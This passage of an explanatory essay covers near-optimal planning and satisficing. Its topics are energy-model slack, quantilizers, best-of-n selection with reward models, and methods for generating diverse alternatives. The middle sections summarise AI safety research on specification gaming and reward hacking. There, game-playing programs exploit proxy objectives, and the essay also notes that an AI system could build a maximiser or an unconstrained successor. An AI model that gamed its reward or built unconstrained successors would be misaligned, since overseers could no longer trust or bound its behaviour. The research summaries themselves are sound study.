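*Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) compared six studies of individual European countries, the western United States and Europe as a whole. At 2 per cent extra cost, wind capacity could differ from the cheapest plan by up to 47 per cent of that plan's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by up to 68 per cent. If the cheapest plan had 100 gigawatts of renewables, solar could change by as much as 68 gigawatts.

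Planners call an optimum *flat* when large changes near it make little difference to the cost. Most energy models are linear, but their optima can still be flat because they contain technologies that can replace each other at similar prices. If a solar-powered system costs 2 per cent more than a wind-powered one, a slack of 2 per cent is enough to switch completely from wind to solar.

The figures are the largest changes in the six studies, so a typical plan within 2 per cent of the minimum may differ much less. They also measure capacity, not whether anyone would prefer the alternatives. But the cheapest plans do have features that people tend to dislike. Lombardi and colleagues mention wind farms crowded onto a few of the windiest sites, and expensive transmission lines that carry little power. They add that nobody knows future costs very accurately, and a slightly different forecast can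 make another plan the cheapest. Insisting on the exact minimum therefore gives up a wide choice of plans for a saving that may not be real.

### What the United Kingdom paid above the minimum

It would help to know how much slack people accept when they build a real system. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) compares the UK's electricity system from 1990 to 2014 with the cheapest system a model could find for the same period, using the same historical technology and fuel costs for both.

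In the main calculation, the real system cost 16 per cent more than the minimum with future costs discounted at 3.5 per cent a year, and 12 per cent more at 8 per cent a year. Trutnevyte repeated the calculation 500 times at each rate, varying the assumptions about demand, costs and technology. The gap ranged from 13 to 23 per cent at the lower rate and from 9 to 17 per cent at the higher one, so errors in the data are unlikely to explain all of it.

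Part of the gap does seem to come from pursuing values that the model omitted. In the early 1990s companies rushed to build gas-fired power stations, while the model's solution had more coal and nuclear power. The regulator wanted new companies to enter a market dominated by coal, and let regional suppliers pass the cost of the new gas power on to customers, despite evidence that it could be more expensive than the power it replaced. After 2005 climate policy brought in more renewables, which the model left out because it had no limit on emissions. It also put no price on air pollution from coal or the long-term storage of nuclear waste. Ministers made policy about competition and the climate, but these values were unstated in the model's objective.

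Another part comes from hindsight. The model used perfect information about the future, including the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after the 2008 crisis. Investors in 1992 didn't have that information. They may have made sensible decisions with the forecasts they had, so their failure to build what turned out to be the cheapest system doesn't show that they were protecting some other value, or even that they were inefficient.

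There was probably some inefficiency too. The nuclear industry was in debt, and tensions left over from nationalisation also affected what companies built. These causes are hard to separate from the others, because a delay to a nuclear plant could reflect bad management, public opposition or both. The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because the gap was only about 5 per cent by 2004 and widened afterwards, as climate policy strengthened and demand fell unexpectedly.

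Trutnevyte concludes that there were purposeful reasons for departing from the minimum, and the gas story supports this. But the range of 9 to 23 per cent is better read as a rough upper limit on what the UK paid for omitted values than as an estimate. One could get a better estimate by running the model with the forecasts of the time and adding the costs of pollution, both of which Trutnevyte suggests for future work.

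The only other evidence Trutnevyte found on an acceptable slack came from interviews in Switzerland, where various stakeholders said they would accept 30 per cent higher costs for a system that met other goals, such as protecting the environment or reducing dependence on imported energy. The question was hypothetical, though, and they might have accepted only a smaller increase if they had had to pay it.

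## Choosing at random among the better options

Many plans can meet an aspiration level, and a simple way to choose among them is to draw one at random. An example in Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows why this can work better than taking the one with the highest score. In the example, a language model can give three answers to a question. Each has a true acceptability, meaning the chance that it is a good answer, and a score that depends 60 per cent on acceptability and 40 per cent on an irrelevant feature that the raters liked.

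| Answer | Probability in the base distribution | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A maximiser picks the third answer, which has an acceptability of 0.40. Drawing from the base distribution gives 0.743 on average, so the maximiser would do better to ignore the scores.

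The score is still of some use. Suppose we discard every answer that scores below 0.6 and draw from the rest in proportion to their base probabilities. Gans doesn't consider this rule, but the same figures give an average of (0.49 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.4) / 0.51, or 0.88. The cutoff correctly removes the second answer. The score ranks the other two in the wrong order, but this does little harm because the third answer is rarely drawn.

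The rule works only because the bad answer is rare. If all three answers were equally likely, drawing from those above 0.6 would average 0.65, barely better than the 0.633 from drawing from all three.

### Taylor's quantilizer

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a general rule of this kind and called it a *quantilizer*. It draws at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, ranked by the objective. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an exact definition, which amounts to this:

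1. Rank all the plans by the objective.
2. Go down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to *q*.
3. Draw one of these plans, giving each its base probability divided by *q*. If the last plan takes the total past *q*, count only the part of its probability that fits.

The draw that gave 0.88 is a quantilizer with *q* = 0.51. When *q* is 1, the rule just draws from the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to plans that occur in the base distribution.

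Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this can do. If *D*(*a*) is the base probability of plan *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then *Q*(*a*) is *D*(*a*)/*q* for a plan above the cut-off, at most *D*(*a*)/*q* for a plan at the cut-off, and zero for a plan below it. So no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If each plan does a hidden amount of harm *c*(*a*) that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) over all plans. This is at most 1/*q* times the sum of *D*(*a*) × *c*(*a*), which is the expected harm of a base draw.

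For example, suppose one plan in 10,000 in the base distribution is disastrous. With *q* at 1 per cent, the chance of choosing a disastrous plan is at most 1 per cent, even if the disastrous plans have the highest scores. In that case, a maximiser would be certain to choose one. The bound is useful for unstated values because it holds even if nobody knows which plans are disastrous or why.

No other rule gets a higher average score with the same protection. If no plan may become more than 1/*q* times as likely, a quantilizer maximises the average score by giving the top plans the full increase until their probabilities add up to 1. Carey points out that a common alternative, maximising a weighted sum of the score and a bonus for typical plans, can lack this protection. It still settles on a single plan, and the hidden harm from that plan could be any size.

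A quantilizer also differs from a random draw among plans that score within a given slack of the best. In the earlier case, one absurd plan scores 10 and a thousand ordinary plans score 9, all equally likely. With a slack of 5 per cent, only the absurd plan is good enough, so the random draw always picks it. A quantilizer with *q* at 5 per cent picks it 2 per cent of the time.

### What the bound assumes

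The bound gives little protection if too many plans in the base distribution are disastrous. If 5 per cent of base plans are disastrous and *q* is 1 per cent, all of the top 1 per cent could be disastrous. This is likely when the only way to get a high score is to do something harmful.

With a well-chosen base distribution, even a badly incomplete objective can help. The recommendation website started with a true value of 18, which fell to 14.14 when its designers maximised revenue and engagement. Suppose they had instead generated small random changes to the existing site, moving each of the four attributes independently by a typical amount of 0.3, and picked at random from the top 10 per cent by revenue and engagement. On average, the sum of revenue and engagement would rise by about 0.74, while diversity and well-being would not change. The true value would then be about 18.7, without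 anybody judging the sites. This works because the original site left some of its resource unused. If it had started at 5 on all four attributes, no change could have improved it.

The proof also assumes that hidden effects are only costs. Carey drops this assumption and splits a plan's worth into its score and a hidden part that averages at least −*k* in the base distribution. The rule with the best guaranteed result depends on how far the hidden part can vary.

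| Hidden part of a plan's worth | Rule with the best guarantee | What it guarantees on average |
|---|---|---|
| Never above zero | Quantilizer | Its average score minus *k*/*q* |
| Never below −*c*, but can be arbitrarily high | Maximise, or draw from the base distribution | The highest score minus *c*, or the average base score minus *k* |
| No limit in either direction | Draw from the base distribution | The average base score minus *k* |

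Hidden benefits are a problem for a quantilizer because it never picks plans below its cut-off. Huge hidden benefits in those plans could offset huge hidden costs in the plans above the cut-off, making the base distribution look harmless on average even though its top plans are terrible. If no plan can lose more than *c*, every plan above the cut-off might lose the full *c*. A maximiser risks the same loss but gets the highest score.

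Modest hidden benefits weaken the guarantee but do not remove it. With *k* = 1 and *q* at 10 per cent, the hidden loss is at most 10 if there are no hidden benefits, and at most 28 if a plan can have hidden benefits of up to 2.

The first row of the table seems about right for a diet, since an ordinary menu has few hidden benefits but can have serious hidden faults. It fits research funding less well. A few projects turn out to be enormously valuable in ways nobody foresaw, and a committee that picks at random from the top tenth by expected publications might exclude most of them.

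In every row, *k* has to be finite. If a plan in the base distribution has a small chance of an unlimited loss, the expected cost is already infinite, so a limit of 1/*q* times that cost guarantees nothing.

Risks also accumulate over repeated decisions. Someone who accepts a 1 per cent chance of disaster a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one, compared with about 1 per cent for someone who draws from the base distribution each time. The increase in risk can be larger if a disaster requires several unusual choices together. Suppose it requires three, each of which comes up once in 1,000 base draws, so that all three coincide once in a billion. If a quantilizer makes each choice separately with *q* at 1 per cent, each can become 100 times as likely, and all three can coincide once in a thousand. Drawing the three choices together as one plan makes the whole combination at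 most 100 times as likely.

MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly. It offers a partial answer to the objection, raised earlier against satisficers, that an AI system could meet its target by building a maximiser. If building one is very rare in the base distribution, it stays fairly rare under a quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, however, that a quantilizer that improves itself or builds a successor has no special reason to make the new system a quantilizer too.

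### Choosing *q*

One way to set *q* is to start from the highest chance of disaster we could accept. If one base plan in 10,000 is disastrous and we can accept a chance of one in 1,000, *q* should be at least 10 per cent. If that one in 1,000 had to cover a hundred independent decisions, even drawing at random from all the base plans would be too dangerous.

It also helps to look at what a smaller *q* gains. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score rises like this:

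| *q* | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 100% |

Each tenfold cut in *q* multiplies the possible risk by ten, while the gain in score gets smaller. If the average hidden harm of a base draw, *k*, can be put in the same units as the score, we can choose the *q* that maximises the guarantee, which is the average score minus *k*/*q*. When a standard deviation of the score is worth 10 and *k* is 0.1, the guarantee is about 16.5 at *q* = 10 per cent, peaks at about 19.4 near *q* = 2.5 per cent, and is below zero by the time *q* falls to 0.1 per cent.

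In practice nobody knows *k* or the share of disastrous plans very well, and the score does not show when *q* is too small. In the example of three answers, reducing *q* from 51 per cent to 2 per cent steadily raises the average score from 0.621 to 0.64, while acceptability falls from 0.88 to 0.80 at *q* = 10 per cent, 0.70 at 5 per cent and 0.40 at 2 per cent. *Embedded Agency* describes the same problem in general terms: adjusting the setting seems to improve performance while increasing the risk of a failure that may be sudden.

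*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open whether an AI system could adjust this threshold as it learns. For a person with access to a judge, it is easier to draw a few plans at thresholds of 50, 10 and 1 per cent and see where the plans start to look worse. The resulting limit accounts only for visible faults, so it is still sensible to leave a margin for hidden ones.

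### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, giving each program a proxy objective that differed from the real one. In one game, a car had to reach a finishing line, but the proxy was how far right it had moved. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy was how far it leaned. In pinball, the proxy was the ordinary score, but Carey wanted the program to avoid a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers.

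The base distribution for each game came from between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people playing. Carey trained some programs to imitate all the recordings and others to imitate only those that scored highest on the proxy, then compared both with programs that maximised the proxy.

The maximisers did badly in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopping robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball program trapped the ball. Quantilizers beat the maximisers in every game, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only with *q* at 1 per cent. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. Oddly, pinball was the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score.

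These experiments were small, and the programs only approximated a quantilizer because they learned from a limited number of recordings. The experiments give more support for not maximising a bad proxy than for using it to choose among demonstrations.

### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

Much more evidence comes from language models, where *best-of-n* selection is common. The system generates *n* answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

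Best-of-*n* has a bound like Taylor's. It can pick a particular answer only if that answer turns up among the *n* draws, so no answer becomes more than *n* times as likely. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n* has the same bound but scores higher on average. Best-of-10 picks an answer at about the 91st percentile of scores on average, while drawing at random from the top 10 per cent averages the 95th. To approximate the quantilizer, we could draw 1,000 answers, keep the top 100 and pick one of those at random.

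Applied to Gans's three answers, best-of-*n* improves the result at first and then makes it worse.

| *n* | Chance of picking the third answer | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.808 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.808 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 |

The first few draws mostly replace the second answer with the first. After that, extra draws mainly raise the chance of finding the third.

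Gans's own calculation is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model itself to produce answers with high scores. In his version, training multiplies each base probability by *e*^(*β* × score), the same formula given earlier for weighted sampling. Acceptability rises to about 0.86 at *β* = 30, then falls to 0.78 at 100 and 0.55 at 200. His figure of 0.40 is the limit as *β* grows without bound.

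Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this pattern well known in 2022. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained others to imitate it. As they selected or trained harder on an imitation's scores, those scores kept rising, while the original's scores rose and then fell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, reproduces their main graph, where the gap between the two scores measures the problem.

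### How often more selection makes answers worse

More recent experiments check answers against known solutions, so they don't need a second model to stand in for the truth. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on three tests of reasoning. They also tried a remedy, training another network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. This network does badly on unusual answers, so they used the size of its error as a penalty.

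| Test | Score only, best *n* | Score only, *n* = 512 | Score minus penalty, *n* = 512 | Penalty only, *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BBH-Hard, picking the highest-scoring of 512 answers almost guaranteed a wrong one. The method in the last column ignores the score and takes the most typical answer, and on two of the tests it beat every method that used the score. Yu and colleagues trained the penalty on GSM8K alone, yet it carried over surprisingly well to other kinds of question.

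Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found over-optimisation much less often than those results suggest. They used public data with 32 answers per question from four language models on five kinds of task, which gave 65 combinations of task and learned reward model. Failures at the highest scores were rare, and all were in coding tasks.

In another experiment, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy never fell by a statistically reliable amount. It clearly fell only when one of the models was given the MATH-500 answers without the questions, peaking at *n* = 4 and dropping 6 percentage points by *n* = 256.

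Performance on the same mathematics test, GSM8K, fell sharply in one set of experiments but not in the other. The experiments used different language models and reward models, and Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers instead of 256. The quality of the reward models is the most likely explanation, but neither experiment isolates its effect. A reward model can be accurate on most answers and still fail on the ones that get selected, because with *n* = 64 nearly half of those come from the top 1 per cent of scores.

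In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a method for finding the best *n*. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, which it uses to look for the point where further selection stops helping. They tested it on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, using small reward models they had trained on deliberately noisy labels. They could find the peak when the true score rose and then fell as *n* increased. If a reward model conflicted with the true score throughout, the best choice was to draw from the base distribution.

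They also used *soft best-of-n*, which draws *n* answers and then picks one by weighted sampling instead of always taking the top-scoring one. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5 per cent of answers, a well-chosen weight raised the true score about 10 per cent above that of ordinary best-of-*n* once *n* reached around 50.

Gui and colleagues prove that, as *n* grows, the average true score under best-of-*n* can't change direction more often than true quality does as the proxy score rises. If quality has a single peak, it is therefore safe to stop increasing *n* when the average true score first declines. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the average changes direction at most once, which is too strong. Suppose answers are good only if they fall between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy score or in the top 0.01 per cent. Best-of-*n* then picks a good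 answer 49 per cent of the time with one draw, 90 per cent with ten, 10 per cent with 1,000 and nearly always with 100,000.

### Why large errors matter more than typical ones

How far selection can go depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose a plan is truly worth either 0 or 1, its score is its worth plus a random error, and it scores 5. The error is then 5 if the plan is worth 0 and 4 if it is worth 1. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 4 is about 90 times as common as one of 5, so the score is strong evidence that the plan is worth 1, and a higher score would be even stronger evidence.

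With Laplace errors, which have a sharper peak and longer tails, the ratio stays the same at every high score, so further selection eventually stops helping. With *heavy-tailed* errors, where extreme values are far more common, the ratio shrinks towards one, and an extremely high score is evidence of almost nothing except an extreme error. Gui and colleagues prove that under heavy tails the selected plan ends up no better on average than a random draw, provided that true worth has an upper limit and the errors don't depend on true worth.

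Their simulations, with up to 512 draws, mostly agreed with the theory. Selection kept helping with bell-curve errors and levelled off with Laplace errors. With the heaviest tails, it helped up to a point and then did harm. With only slightly heavy tails, the true value was still rising at 512 draws, although the theory predicts a later fall. A score that worked at 500 draws may therefore not be safe at 10,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports simulations with up to 65,536 draws. True value rose throughout with bell-curve errors, but over-optimisation appeared when both the errors and the true values had heavy tails.

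*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-*n* avoids the most severe failures for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, unlike reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the base model. This may be partly because best-of-*n* limits how much likelier any answer can become. Training can make an answer that almost never occurred before very likely, whereas best-of-*n* can choose that answer only if it is drawn.

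In all these cases, heavy tails eventually make choosing by score no better than a random draw, but no worse either. Selection can do worse than a random draw when errors are related to true quality. Gui and colleagues show that this happens even with bell-curve errors if the errors vary most for the worst plans, because the highest scores then come mainly from bad plans. In one such simulation, the score still ranked pairs of plans correctly up to 83 per cent of the time. Omitted values that compete with the stated ones create a similar relationship, because sacrificing them raises the score.

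### Thresholds for language models, and what caution costs

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models with SITAlign, a method that maximises one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. To justify a threshold, the researchers generated 20 answers per prompt and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless. With a threshold for harmlessness, SITAlign did 22.3 percentage points better in GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness than an earlier method that combines several scores.

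This is a sensible way to handle two stated values, but it still maximises, and it does not protect a value that has no score. The figure of 90 per cent describes typical answers above the level, and a system that searches for the most helpful of them might find harmful ones more often than that figure suggests. Drawing at random from the answers above the level would avoid this but lose some helpfulness.

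That drawback is the main objection to all these methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that satisficers and quantilizers are an inefficient safety measure because they restrict a system's planning everywhere, including where maximising would be harmless. If the base distribution is what people do, a quantilizer with *q* at 1 per cent is at most 100 times as likely as a person to choose any given plan, so it will almost never choose a brilliant plan that people would choose once in a billion times. This limit matters a great deal for an AI system meant to outdo people, and much less for someone choosing a menu.

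The effect of a limit on accuracy depends on the score. For most of the reward models that Gui and colleagues examined, a strict limit would have reduced accuracy with no benefit, whereas Yu and colleagues lost 8 percentage points on school mathematics by having no limit. Gui and colleagues suggest imposing a limit only when there is evidence of a problem. They use half of the data to check whether the highest-scoring answers are worse than average. If so, they use the same half to choose a maximum *n*, then test it on the other half. This method requires known correct answers, which are available for mathematics problems but not for most plans.

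## Generating alternatives that differ from one another

If most good plans are alike, a judge who reads five drawn at random may see much the same plan five times. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, set out to produce a short list of plans that all do well on the stated objectives but differ as much as possible in the actions they call for. They had public planning in mind, where some issues are qualitative and others are unknown or "unrevealed by decisionmakers". Plans that score almost equally well in a model can differ drastically in practice, so one may be much better than another on the issues the model leaves out.

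In a test on a regional planning commission's land-use problem, the method produced plans that used land very differently but all performed well on the modelled objectives.

### Hop, skip and jump

Brill and colleagues named their method "hop, skip and jump". DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2019), in *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, break it into six steps:

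1. Find the best plan by any method.
2. Choose a slack.
3. Turn the old objective into a constraint, so that every later plan must score within the slack of the best.
4. Write a new objective, which is to minimise the total of all the variables that were above zero in earlier plans.
5. Solve the new problem, add any newly used variables to the list, and repeat.
6. Stop when the plans no longer change much.

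Let *c*(*x*) be the cost of plan *x*, *c*\* the lowest possible cost and *s* the slack. Once the cheapest plan is known, each round minimises the sum of *x*ₖ over all *k* in *K*, where *K* is the list of variables used so far. The plan must satisfy the original constraints and *c*(*x*) ≤ (1 + *s*)*c*\*.

Suppose a town needs 100 units of electricity and can buy wind power at $10 a unit, solar at $11, hydro at $12 and biomass at $14. The cheapest plan is all wind, for $1,000. With a slack of 10 per cent, the town can spend up to $1,100, which leaves $100 for replacing wind with other sources. Replacing a unit of wind costs an extra $1 with solar, $2 with hydro and $4 with biomass.

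| Plan | Wind | Solar | Hydro | Biomass | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Round 1: minimise wind | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | $1,100 |
| Round 2: minimise wind + solar | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | $1,100 |
| Round 3: minimise wind + solar + hydro | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 | $1,100 |

In the first round, $100 is exactly enough to replace all the wind with solar. In the second, solar no longer helps, and $100 pays for either 50 units of hydro or 25 of biomass. Hydro replaces more, so the new plan uses hydro, with the rest from wind, the cheapest source. In the third, only biomass helps. After that, every source has appeared, and because the four amounts always add up to 100, all plans tie on the next objective.

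Someone who compares the all-wind plan with the half-hydro plan may realise that they care about having power on calm days, a preference nobody had written down.

Willis and Petraglia (1987), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, applied the method to Stigler's diet problem. The cheapest diet costs 10.86 cents a day at 1939 prices and consists of wheat flour, beef liver, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. With a slack of 2 per cent, the alternatives were not very different, and even in the first, 9.30 of the 11.07 cents went on foods from the cheapest diet. With a slack of 10 per cent, only 5.92 of the first alternative's 11.90 cents went on those foods, and corn meal, evaporated milk and lard were added. In the sixth alternative, 9.70 cents went on foods from earlier diets, so further rounds would probably have added little.

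### Getting stuck, and measuring distance instead

Small changes to step 4 can change which plan the solver returns. A common variation weights each variable by the number of earlier plans that used it. In the town's third round, wind would count double because two earlier plans used it, while solar and hydro would count once. The all-solar plan would score 100 and the biomass plan 150, so the solver would return the all-solar plan again.

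van de Laar (2025), in *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models*, points out another way to get stuck. If a plan uses every variable and their total is already as low as possible, minimising the total just returns the same plan.

Price and Keppo, in *Modelling to generate alternatives*, avoid this by measuring the distance between two plans directly, adding up the differences in each variable. They then look for the plan farthest from its nearest earlier plan. If the earlier plans were all wind and all solar, the town's next plan would be a third each of wind, solar and hydro. This plan is 133 units from both earlier ones, whereas the half-hydro plan is only 100 from all wind.

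In a model of the global energy system, Price and Keppo found more diverse plans this way than with hop, skip and jump. It takes more computing time, because measuring distance adds yes-or-no variables that make each round harder to solve.

### Random directions

A simpler method keeps the limit on cost, gives each variable a random weight between −1 and 1, and minimises the weighted sum. Each new set of weights usually gives a different plan. The rounds are independent, so they can run in parallel, while hop, skip and jump has to finish one plan before starting the next.

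When the problem is linear, this method returns corners. The town's near-optimal set has only four, which are the plans in the table, so random weights would never return any other plan. A large problem has many more corners. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) notes that random directions would find all of them given unlimited time, but the method has no rule for when to stop.

One can also minimise and maximise each variable in turn, which takes two solutions per variable and gives the range of each. But the ranges are misleading when read together. The town can do without either wind or solar, but not both, because hydro and biomass alone would cost at least $1,200. Lombardi and colleagues give a similar warning about onshore and offshore wind.

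Corners can also be combined into new plans. The near-optimal set of any linear problem is *convex*, meaning that every mixture of two plans in the set is also in it. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of importing fuels and chemicals made with electricity, relies on this property. It first maps the boundary of the near-optimal set, after which any plan inside the boundary is known to be feasible and near-optimal. The average of the town's four plans, for instance, has 56.25 units of wind, 25 of solar, 12.5 of hydro and 6.25 of biomass. It costs $1,075 and can be found without running the solver again.

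### Sampling typical plans

A judge may want to see ordinary good plans as well as extreme ones. Sampling uniformly from the near-optimal set provides the ordinary ones, because the chance of drawing a plan from any part of the set is proportional to that part's size.

The obvious way to do this is *rejection sampling*, drawing plans from a larger, simpler set and throwing away those that break a constraint. For the town, we could draw solar between 0 and 100 units, hydro between 0 and 50 and biomass between 0 and 25, and let wind supply the rest. One draw in six would cost $1,100 or less. That is fine with three amounts, but for a near-optimal set of the same shape with ten amounts, we would keep only one draw in 3,628,800.

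*Hit-and-run* sampling avoids the waste by never leaving the set:

1. Start from any plan in the set.
2. Choose a random direction.
3. Find how far one can go in that direction, and in the opposite one, before breaking a constraint.
4. Move to a random point on the line between those two ends, and repeat.

Suppose the town starts from the $1,075 mixture and the random direction swaps wind for solar. Solar can fall to zero or rise to 50 units, where the cost reaches $1,100. If the random point has 35 units of solar, the new plan has 46.25 units of wind and the same amounts of hydro and biomass. Most directions would change all four amounts.

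After enough steps, the plans cover the set evenly. Successive plans are close together, so people usually keep plans only at regular intervals. The method is also popular outside planning. *Distributional statistics of nonequilibrium* (2026) uses it in physics to sample probability distributions with a given average energy, and *Higher-Order Hit-&-Run Samplers for Linearly Constrained Densities* (2026) cites several studies on metabolism.

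Uniform sampling rarely produces extreme alternatives. The town's samples would average 25 units of solar, and only one in a thousand would have more than 90. A judge who saw twenty of them would probably not learn that the town could run on solar alone.

Whether a sample is even also depends on how we describe the plans. Suppose we split solar into rooftop panels and panels in fields, at the same price. The town has the same choices as before, but an even sample averages 40 units of solar instead of 25, because plans with a lot of solar can divide it in more ways. No description is neutral, so it makes sense to use the distinctions the judge cares about, and to keep solar as one variable if residents don't mind where the panels go.

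Hop, skip and jump has the same difficulty. DeCarolis and colleagues left fuel supply and processing out of the new objective because coal has more of these steps than other technologies, and counting them would have penalised coal unfairly.

### Plans made of yes-or-no choices

Mixing and hit-and-run don't work for rosters. Either Alice works on Monday night or Ben does, and half of each isn't a roster.

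Hop, skip and jump still works for a power grid whose lines can be on or off. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) applies it by minimising the number of lines that stay on from the earlier plan. Another option is a *no-good cut*, a constraint that forbids the exact plan just found. Several fields invented such techniques independently, and *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025) reports that no one has yet reviewed them comprehensively.

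The modelling program Pyomo includes both kinds of search. Its documentation, *Generating Alternative (Near-)Optimal Solutions*, gives an example with four items worth 10, 40, 30 and 50, weighing 5, 4, 6 and 3, and a bag that can hold a weight of 10. The best choice is the second and fourth items, worth 90. If we forbid that choice, the next best is the third and fourth, worth 80. In a large problem, though, the next-best plan may differ from the best only by a trivial change, such as two nurses swapping one shift.

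Pyomo can also search for the plan that changes the most choices. Starting from the best bag, this would give either the first item alone, worth 10, or the third alone, worth 30. So a search for different plans needs a limit on how much value can be lost.

Choosing values at random may not sample these plans evenly. In an example from Vavrille and colleagues, two variables can each be 0 or 1, but not both 0, which leaves three solutions. A solver that repeatedly gives a random value to a randomly chosen variable will return (1, 1) a quarter of the time and each of the others three-eighths of the time, because setting either variable to 0 forces the other to be 1.

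Their remedy is to add random constraints until few solutions remain:

1. Look for 16 solutions. If there are fewer, pick one of them at random and stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a few variables, list every combination of their values, and keep each combination with a probability of, say, 1 in 32.
3. Require the plan to match one of the combinations kept. On average, this leaves a thirty-second of the solutions.
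4. If no solution is left, drop the new constraint. Either way, go back to the first step.

The samples aren't perfectly even, because similar plans tend to be kept or eliminated together, but in the tests they were more even than those from the simple method. For a Renault Mégane with more than 1.4 trillion valid configurations, the new method took about 59 milliseconds per sample. It was also faster than the simple method on an on-call scheduling problem.

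### Drawing plans in proportion to their score

Sometimes there are too many candidates to list, and their scores are only partly reliable. Chemists can compute a rough score for how well a molecule should bind to a protein, but they need a laboratory test to confirm that it does. In 2021 Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced *generative flow networks*, which learn to build molecules piece by piece, producing each finished molecule with probability proportional to its score. The name refers to an analogy with water flowing through branching pipes. At each unfinished molecule, as much flows out as flows in, and the amount that reaches a finished molecule equals its score.

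Suppose one molecule scores 10 and a very different one scores 9. A maximiser would always propose the first. Sampling in proportion to score picks the first 53 per cent of the time and the second 47 per cent, so a batch of ten draws will almost certainly include both. If the first scored highly because of an error, the laboratory can still test the second.

The weakness is that the probabilities depend on the scale of the score. Adding 100 to both scores would make the two candidates almost equally likely to be drawn. As with the weighted sampling described earlier, many mediocre candidates can also crowd out a few good ones. Raising the scores to a power before drawing counters this, but moves the method back towards maximising.

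### Improving a plan on the way to feasibility

*Superiorization* modifies a procedure that looks for a feasible plan by correcting broken constraints. Before each correction, it adds a small step that improves the objective. These steps shrink fast enough that their total length is limited, so with a suitable procedure the corrections still lead to a feasible plan.

Researchers have used superiorization in radiotherapy planning. Doctors set a minimum dose for the tumour and maximum doses for the organs around it, and the planner must choose the strengths of many small beams. A pure feasibility search stops when the plan meets every limit. Superiorization can also, for example, reduce the total dose without having to find the lowest possible total.

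Barshad and Censor (2025), in *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions*, compare the idea to Simon's satisficing. They report that it often works well in practice, especially on very large problems where exact optimisation takes a lot of computation. But nobody has proved in general that the result scores at least as well as it would without the extra steps, and there are known counterexamples. They prove that the result does score at least as well under certain conditions, though one usually can't check these while the procedure is running.

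Each run gives one plan. Different starting points may lead to different plans, but the method does nothing to make them differ, so it suits someone who needs a decent feasible plan more than someone who needs a varied set.

### Near-duplicates, gaps and long lists

A set of alternatives can fail in ways that are easy to miss if one looks only at its size.

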